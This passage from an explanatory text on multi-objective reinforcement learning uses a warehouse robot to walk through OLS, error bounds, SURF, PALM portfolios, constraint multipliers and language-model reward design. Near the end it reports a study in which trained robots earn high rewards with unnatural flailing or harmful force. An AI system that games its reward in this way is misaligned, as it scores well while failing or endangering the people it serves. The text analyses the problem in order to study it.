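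Someone also has to decide which groups to ask and how much each group's answers should count, and those decisions are weights too. Involving more people therefore still requires judgement, but it can move the decision to someone entitled to make it, such as the water authority. Offering these people a set of trained policies would let them choose between results instead of weights, but someone has to produce the set first. In the warehouse, the owner is entitled to decide, so the engineer only needed to ask them whether a rough, busy hour was better than an hour with the robot parked.

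## Having software search the weightings

Software can select which weightings to train with, producing a set of policies for the owner to choose from. Some search methods also calculate, after every training run, how much better an undiscovered policy could be.

### Training where the lines cross

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek designed *Optimistic Linear Support* (OLS), an algorithm that builds a convex coverage set one policy at a time. They developed it for teams of agents that must coordinate their actions, but it works with any method that finds the best policy for a given weighting.

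OLS starts by putting all the weight on one objective, then all of it on the other. For the warehouse robot, a delivery weight of 0 gives P5 and a delivery weight of 1 gives P1. Their weighted sums, plotted against the delivery weight w, are the lines 10 − 10w and 10w. The lines cross at w = 0.5, which is a *corner weight*, a weight where the best policy found so far changes.

OLS trains at 0.5 next and gets P3. The line for P3 crosses the line for P1 at 0.7 and the line for P5 at 0.3, and training at those weights gives P2 and P4. The corner weights are now 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are the robot's switching points. Training there gives no higher weighted sum than the policies already found, so the search ends. After nine training runs, the engineer has the complete table and the owner can pick P4.

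A theorem Cheng proved in 1988 lets the search ignore all other weights. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the best weighted sum found so far follows a straight line, while the best available sum is convex. The gap between them is therefore also convex, so it is largest at one end of the interval. If no better policy exists at either corner weight, none exists between them.

Nine evenly spaced weights also find all five policies, but they find only three if the engineer scores gentleness from 0 to 100. OLS would still find all five in nine runs, because its corner weights change with the units. Its third run would use a delivery weight of 0.91 instead of 0.5 and would again produce P3.

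### How much could still be missing

Each run also rules out some robots. After the first two runs, the engineer knows that no robot makes more than 10 deliveries an hour or scores more than 10 for gentleness. The best robot not yet ruled out is therefore (10, 10). With equal weights, its weighted sum would be 10, compared with 5 for P1 and P5, so the largest possible gain is 5.

The third run shows that deliveries and gentleness never add up to more than 14. At a delivery weight of 0.7, the best robot that could still exist would score (10, 4), with a weighted sum of 8.2. P1 and P3 both have 7, so the possible gain is at most 1.2. A graph of the best available sum against the delivery weight gives the same limit. The curve is convex, so between two tested weights it can't rise above the straight line joining their results.

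| Run | Delivery weight | Result | Largest possible gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | P5 | no limit yet |
| 2 | 1 | P1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | P3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | P2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | P4 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.8 | nothing better | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.2 | nothing better | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.6 | nothing better | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.4 | nothing better | 0 |

OLS always trains next at the corner weight where the possible gain is the largest share of the best possible sum, so it trains at 0.8 and 0.2 before 0.6 and 0.4.

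The last column applies to every owner whose utility is a weighted sum. After three runs, the engineer could promise any such owner a loss of at most 1.2 without knowing their weights. After five runs, that maximum falls to 0.33. The remaining four runs only confirm that the set is complete, so an engineer short of time could reasonably skip them.

Roijers and colleagues measured how much time early stopping saves. On random coordination problems with 110 agents and two objectives, OLS on average took 71 seconds to find the full set of 44.5 solutions. When they allowed a loss of 1 per cent, it took 1.3 seconds and found 5.5 solutions.

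The search takes much longer with more objectives. On problems with 25 agents, the full set grew from 10.6 solutions with two objectives to 68.8 with three and 295.1 with four. Allowing a loss of 10 per cent reduced these to 3.0, 34.8 and 221.7, a much smaller proportional reduction with four objectives than with two. With three objectives, there are also about twice as many corner weights as solutions, so a set of 69 policies would take roughly 200 training runs, or about two days at 15 minutes each. A complete search is probably impractical for the 16 reward terms of the miniature humanoid.

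An owner who can say roughly how much each goal matters can shorten the search. If the warehouse owner says that a point of gentleness is worth at least as much as a delivery, the delivery weight is at most 0.5. OLS would then train at 0, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives P5, P3 and P4, and check 0.2 and 0.4. That takes five runs instead of nine.

### When training falls short

These limits assume that each run finds the best policy for its weighting. If training at 0.5 went badly and returned a robot with a weighted sum of 5 instead of 7, OLS would find no improvement, because P1 and P5 already achieve 5. It would stop after three runs with the two most extreme robots and report a possible gain of 0, even though an owner with equal weights could gain 2.

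Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues adapted the algorithm to imperfect training in *Bounded Approximations for Linear Multi-Objective Planning Under Uncertainty*. If every run reaches at least a known share of the best weighted sum, the finished set reaches at least that share for every weighting. Their version allows for the shortfall by raising its estimate of what could still be achieved at each tested weighting.

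For example, suppose the engineer is guaranteed at least 95 per cent of the best sum and gets the same results as before. After five runs, the largest possible gain is 0.77 instead of 0.33. The possible gain never falls to 0, because even after nine runs a robot up to 5 per cent better could exist at any weight. The proof also assumes that the engineer can measure each trained policy's value vector exactly, which takes extra test runs in practice.

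If nobody knows how far training falls short, the algorithm offers no guarantee and picks a corner weight at random, because it can't work out which one matters most. Roijers and colleagues tested this case on road maintenance, which involves balancing contractors' costs against traffic delays. An exact search took 40 minutes on average, while an approximate one that spent 20 seconds on each weighting took less than three minutes and solved 42 per cent of the problems optimally. They could calculate that percentage only because the problems were small enough to solve exactly.

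Reinforcement learning with large neural networks is usually in this position. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines OLS with a deep-learning method and acknowledges that nobody can give an upper limit on the error. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses a similar combination to produce a set of policies for running an electricity grid, and ranks corner weights by their distance from an assumed upper limit. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that a newer search over corner weights finds a complete set in finitely many steps, but the proof assumes an optimal policy for every corner weight.

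With neural networks, OLS is still a sensible way to choose the next weighting, but finishing the search doesn't prove that the set is complete. An engineer could repeat a run before concluding that a corner weight yields nothing better. In the failed example, one repeat at 0.5 might have found P3.

Roijers and colleagues report in their survey that reusing policies from earlier runs greatly reduces the experience needed to learn a policy for a similar weighting. But a reused policy may keep the new run close to what the agent already does, so starting from scratch is probably safer for checking that the search hasn't missed anything.

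### Spreading policies evenly

OLS searches for policies that would raise the weighted sum. It isn't designed to space them evenly, so it can leave wide gaps between neighbouring policies on a smooth front. SURF uses estimates of traversal speed to choose weights, aiming for equal distances between policies along the front.

For the smooth version of the robot, the best gentleness at D deliveries is 10 − D²/10. Suppose the engineer wants five robots and starts with delivery weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These give 0, 1.7, 5, 10 and 10 deliveries, so the last two robots are identical. The straight-line distances between neighbouring value vectors are 1.7, 4.0, 9.0 and 0, which add up to 14.7.

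Four equal steps would be about 3.7 each. The engineer can use the accumulated distances to estimate that weights of 0.37, 0.55 and 0.65 lie 3.7, 7.4 and 11.0 along the front. Training with these weights produces robots that make 3.0, 6.0 and 9.2 deliveries, and the gaps are now 3.1, 4.1, 5.8 and 1.7. Repeating the procedure would even them out further.

SURF does the same, but it fits a smooth curve to the accumulated distances and moves only part of the way towards the new weights each time, because the distances are unreliable while the policies are only partly trained. Each policy continues training from where it stopped, so changing the weights doesn't discard its earlier training.

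Jiang and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the error in the estimated positions shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of steps along the front. Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the floor to a quarter. The proof requires a smooth front on which every change of weight changes the policy. Neither version of the robot meets this requirement, because the original has only five separate policies and, in the smooth version, all delivery weights above 0.67 produce the same policy.

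The table compares SURF, evenly spaced weights and OLS on three standard test problems, with the same amount of training for each method. It shows the ratio of the widest gap between neighbouring policies to the narrowest.

| Problem | Even weights | OLS | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.2 | 26.9 | 1.5 |
| Fishing and collecting wood | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Mountain car | 75.0 | 9.5 | 3.8 |

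The mountain-car results varied a lot between repetitions. On the fishing problem, all the methods covered the front about equally well, so the only benefit was more even spacing. But policies can be evenly spaced without being on the Pareto front, as happened on Deep Sea Treasure with a method that merges trained models (ratio 1.04).

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual accuracy. SURF more than halved the variation in the gaps compared with evenly spaced weights. Hypervolume rose from 3.76 to 4.03, but this improvement is less certain because the standard deviations were above 0.3.

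Evenly spaced policies are convenient for an owner who wants to look at a few clearly different robots. But the spacing depends on the units, because SURF adds the distance in deliveries to the distance in points of gentleness. If gentleness were scored from 0 to 100, it would account for nearly all the total distance, and the robots would be evenly spaced in gentleness almost regardless of deliveries.

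### Keeping only a few policies

A complete set can contain more policies than anyone wants to store or compare. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small *portfolio* of language models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting. Their algorithm, PALM, has three stages:

- it lays out a grid of weightings, with finer steps where a weight is small, since going from 0.05 to 0.1 doubles an objective's importance and going from 0.45 to 0.5 barely changes it;
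- it produces a model for a grid point only if it can't show that an existing model is good enough there;
- it removes models that the others make unnecessary.

In the second stage, the straight-line limit that OLS uses is one way to show that a model is good enough. Suppose the warehouse engineer accepts a loss of 10 per cent, uses a simple grid in steps of 0.1, and has trained at 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.2, P5 has a weighted sum of 8, and the best possible sum is at most 8.8. P5 therefore achieves at least 91 per cent of the best, so the engineer doesn't need to train there. At 0.3, the figures are 7 and 8.2, or 85 per cent, so the engineer has to train. The only other point that needs training is 0.7. Five runs therefore cover all eleven grid points.

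The engineer can then keep only P2 and P4 and discard the other three robots, because one of these two always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best weighted sum. They fall furthest short at the extreme weightings, where they score 9 compared with 10 for P1 or P5. The warehouse owner would still get P4, while an owner with equal weights would get a robot that scores 6.5 instead of 7.

Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the portfolio, but it is very loose. For two objectives and a promise of 80 per cent of the best weighted sum, less a small allowance, the limit can be over 500 models. For five objectives with the same settings, it is about 30 billion. In their experiments, a handful of models was enough:

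| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Models produced | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safe answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| Quality of answers | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

On the mathematics task, the search sometimes skipped none of the grid, but on the task with four objectives it skipped 99.9 per cent. The portfolios generally came closer to the best weighted sum than the same number of models produced with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM had an advantage in that comparison because it produced 11 or 12 models and kept five, while the other methods produced only five. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the search on an evenly spaced grid with a similar number of models, and PALM's own grid still generally did better.

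The guarantee still holds when training is imperfect, but it is weaker because any shortfall in training adds to the error. Kim and colleagues measure the loss against what their training method can achieve, since nobody knows the true optimum for a language model. If the method is poor for every weighting, the portfolio can look complete and still contain only poor models.

An example from the safe-answers task shows why evenly spaced weights can be wasteful. Kim and colleagues asked a model whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. Equal weights on quality and safety gave almost the same answer as putting all the weight on safety. PALM had chosen weights of about 0.7 for quality and 0.3 for safety, which gave an answer different from those at both extremes. In this task and the helpful-assistant one, the software applies the weights while it generates an answer, so each model counted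 in the table is a setting that needs no separate training.

### When preferences change

A stored set also saves work when the owner's priorities change. Suppose the warehouse starts to handle sturdier goods, and the owner's delivery weight rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The engineer recalculates the five weighted sums, finds that P3 now has the highest, and switches the robot to it. If the engineer had kept only P2, they would have to train again.

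Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek give the example of a mining company that sends vans of workers to gold and silver mines every morning. The best plan depends on that day's prices. If the company has calculated a convex coverage set in advance, it can use the latest prices without working out a new plan each time. Language-model providers could use a portfolio in the same way to serve users with different preferences without training a model for each. Kim and colleagues add that a portfolio could provide presets for people who can't state their weights.

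A convex coverage set is often much smaller than the Pareto front. In coordination problems with 30 agents and five objectives, Roijers and colleagues found an average of 1,575 solutions in the set and 51,745 on the front. The smaller set can still serve owners with other kinds of utility if they accept mixtures of policies and judge them by averages. But a stored set is of limited use once the objectives change. If the owner begins to care about electricity, the engineer can measure how much each robot uses, but the earlier runs didn't reward saving electricity, so they may have missed a more efficient robot.

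### Setting limits instead of weights

Some owners find it easier to name a minimum than a weight. Suppose this owner asks for as many deliveries as possible with a gentleness of at least 6. The best single policy is P3, with 7 deliveries an hour. If only the average gentleness has to reach 6, a mixture of policies does better. Using P2 for one third of the time and P3 for two thirds gives an average gentleness of 4/3 + 14/3 = 6 and 3 + 14/3 ≈ 7.67 deliveries an hour.

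An ordinary algorithm can look for this mixture by maximising

deliveries + λ × (gentleness − 6)

The *multiplier* λ is a weight on gentleness that the software adjusts by itself. It raises λ when gentleness is below 6 and lowers it when gentleness is above 6. Suppose it changes λ by 0.05 for each point of difference and trains fully after each change. At λ = 0, training produces P1, which is six points short, so λ rises to 0.3. Training then produces P2, which is two points short, so λ rises in steps of 0.1 until it passes 0.67, above which training produces P3.

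From then on, λ cycles through three values. Training gives P2 at 0.65, P3 at 0.75 and P3 again at 0.70, and then λ returns to 0.65. The robot uses P2 one third of the time and P3 two thirds, which is the mixture the owner asked for. The engineer has to keep both policies because the last one trained is only part of the mixture. In practice, software usually adjusts the multiplier during a single training run, since full training after each change would take too long.

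At λ = 2/3, a delivery counts for 1.5 points of gentleness, which is the same as a delivery weight of 0.6. The software has found the switching point between P2 and P3 without anyone choosing a weight. Like any weight, a multiplier can't select a policy that no weighted sum selects, such as robot B, whose value vector is (6, 6).

The owner still has to choose the minimum. With a minimum gentleness of 6, the mixture has a utility of 0.3 × 7.67 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.5, one point less than P4. A minimum of 9 would have produced P4, but the owner had no reason to choose 9 over 6. If a safety rule or a contract sets the minimum, this problem disappears, and a limit then describes what people want better than a weight does.

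The owner can also use the multiplier to revise the minimum, because it shows how many deliveries an hour would be lost for each extra point of gentleness. At a minimum of 6, the loss is 0.67. This owner would accept a loss of up to 2.33, so the minimum should rise. Between P3 and P4 the loss is 1.5, which is still acceptable, but beyond P4 it is 4. By deciding whether to accept each loss, the owner would arrive at P4 without ever stating a weight.

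### Letting a language model revise the reward

OLS, SURF and PALM take the list of objectives as given, but other software rewrites the reward itself. A language model writes several reward functions in code from a description of the task. The software trains a policy with each, then feeds the results back to the language model to generate better versions. One such system, Eureka, wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The best led to success in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka then revised the best one using data on how its parts had changed during training.

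*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six systems of this kind on a shared benchmark called BIRD. In most cases, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of a single winner, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other system was consistently better than its rivals.

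The BIRD team then tested 30 design choices, including some of their own, by adding them to existing systems. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- judging rewards by whether the policy succeeded at the task;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work.

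These tests covered nine tasks, so some of the other 26 may help on other tasks. Still, the results give little support for elaborate search procedures. The team also built a new system by adding five fairly simple choices to Lee and colleagues' reward design agent, and two versions of it ranked first and second overall.

Later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. The BIRD team suggest that this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and the language model mainly adjusts their coefficients after the first round. If so, the software ends up doing what the warehouse engineer did. RF-Agent, another of the systems, is designed to prevent this by treating changes to the weights and changes to the reward's structure as separate moves. No choice of coefficients can make up for a missing term, such as the navigable lake in the reservoir example.

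Software can also fit the coefficients to comparisons instead of guessing them. In a system called R*, a language model writes small programs that compare pieces of recorded behaviour. The system then adjusts the reward's numbers to agree with those comparisons, using the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the total rewards of the two recordings, so a clear preference for A means A should earn much more. A few comparisons can narrow the weights a lot. For example, if the warehouse owner prefers P4 to both P3 and P5, the delivery weight must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. But in R*, the preferences come from programs that a language model wrote, so they reflect the model's estimate of what people want.

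### High scores and strange behaviour

Two members of the BIRD team watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected. Of 67 policies that had learned to control a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's standard reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, because the robots flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

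The benchmark's own reward allows such behaviour, so the language model isn't the only cause. The team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored about as well. Software that searches harder for a high score is likely to find more behaviour like this. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain.

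The study was small, with only two raters, both from the team. They agreed well about whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well about how natural its movements looked (0.54). On the humanoid tasks, however, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so it is very unlikely that other people would have found the movements normal.

### Less blind or only faster

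An automated loop tries more policies than a person does. Forty is about ten times as many as the experts in Booth and colleagues' sessions managed. The loop can also add terms the designer forgot, which OLS can't do. If the task description mentions that the warehouse pays for its own electricity, a language model may well include power use in the reward.

Feedback from the agents they train may help these systems less. The BIRD team let Eureka write 16 rewards for each of ten robot-arm tasks. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them in rounds. On the other three, writing them all at once did worst, so feedback helped where the task was still hard.

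The rewards also didn't move closer to the benchmark's own reward over time. Across 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance between them fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. That isn't necessarily bad, since a reward that helps an agent learn can differ from the standard people use to judge the agent. But it means a better score is no evidence that the software has found a reward that matches what the designer values.

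The more basic problem is that these loops keep whatever scores highest on a single measure. Suppose the engineer asks for the most deliveries from a robot with a gentleness of at least 4. A perfect search would return P2, the same robot that the engineer accepted after two runs, and the owner would lose the same 2.0. The search would return P4 if it maximized the owner's utility instead, but the engineer would first have to know the owner's weights.

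Such a search also doesn't show how much better another trade-off could be. OLS can calculate limits on that only if every run maximises a weighted sum of the same objectives, and a language model may change the terms from one reward to the next.

The engineer could make better use of the 40 policies by measuring deliveries and gentleness for each one, whatever reward it was trained on. The engineer could then discard every policy that another beats on both objectives and show the rest to the owner. This needs no further training, and if the search produced P3 or P4, the owner would see it even though P2 had the highest score.
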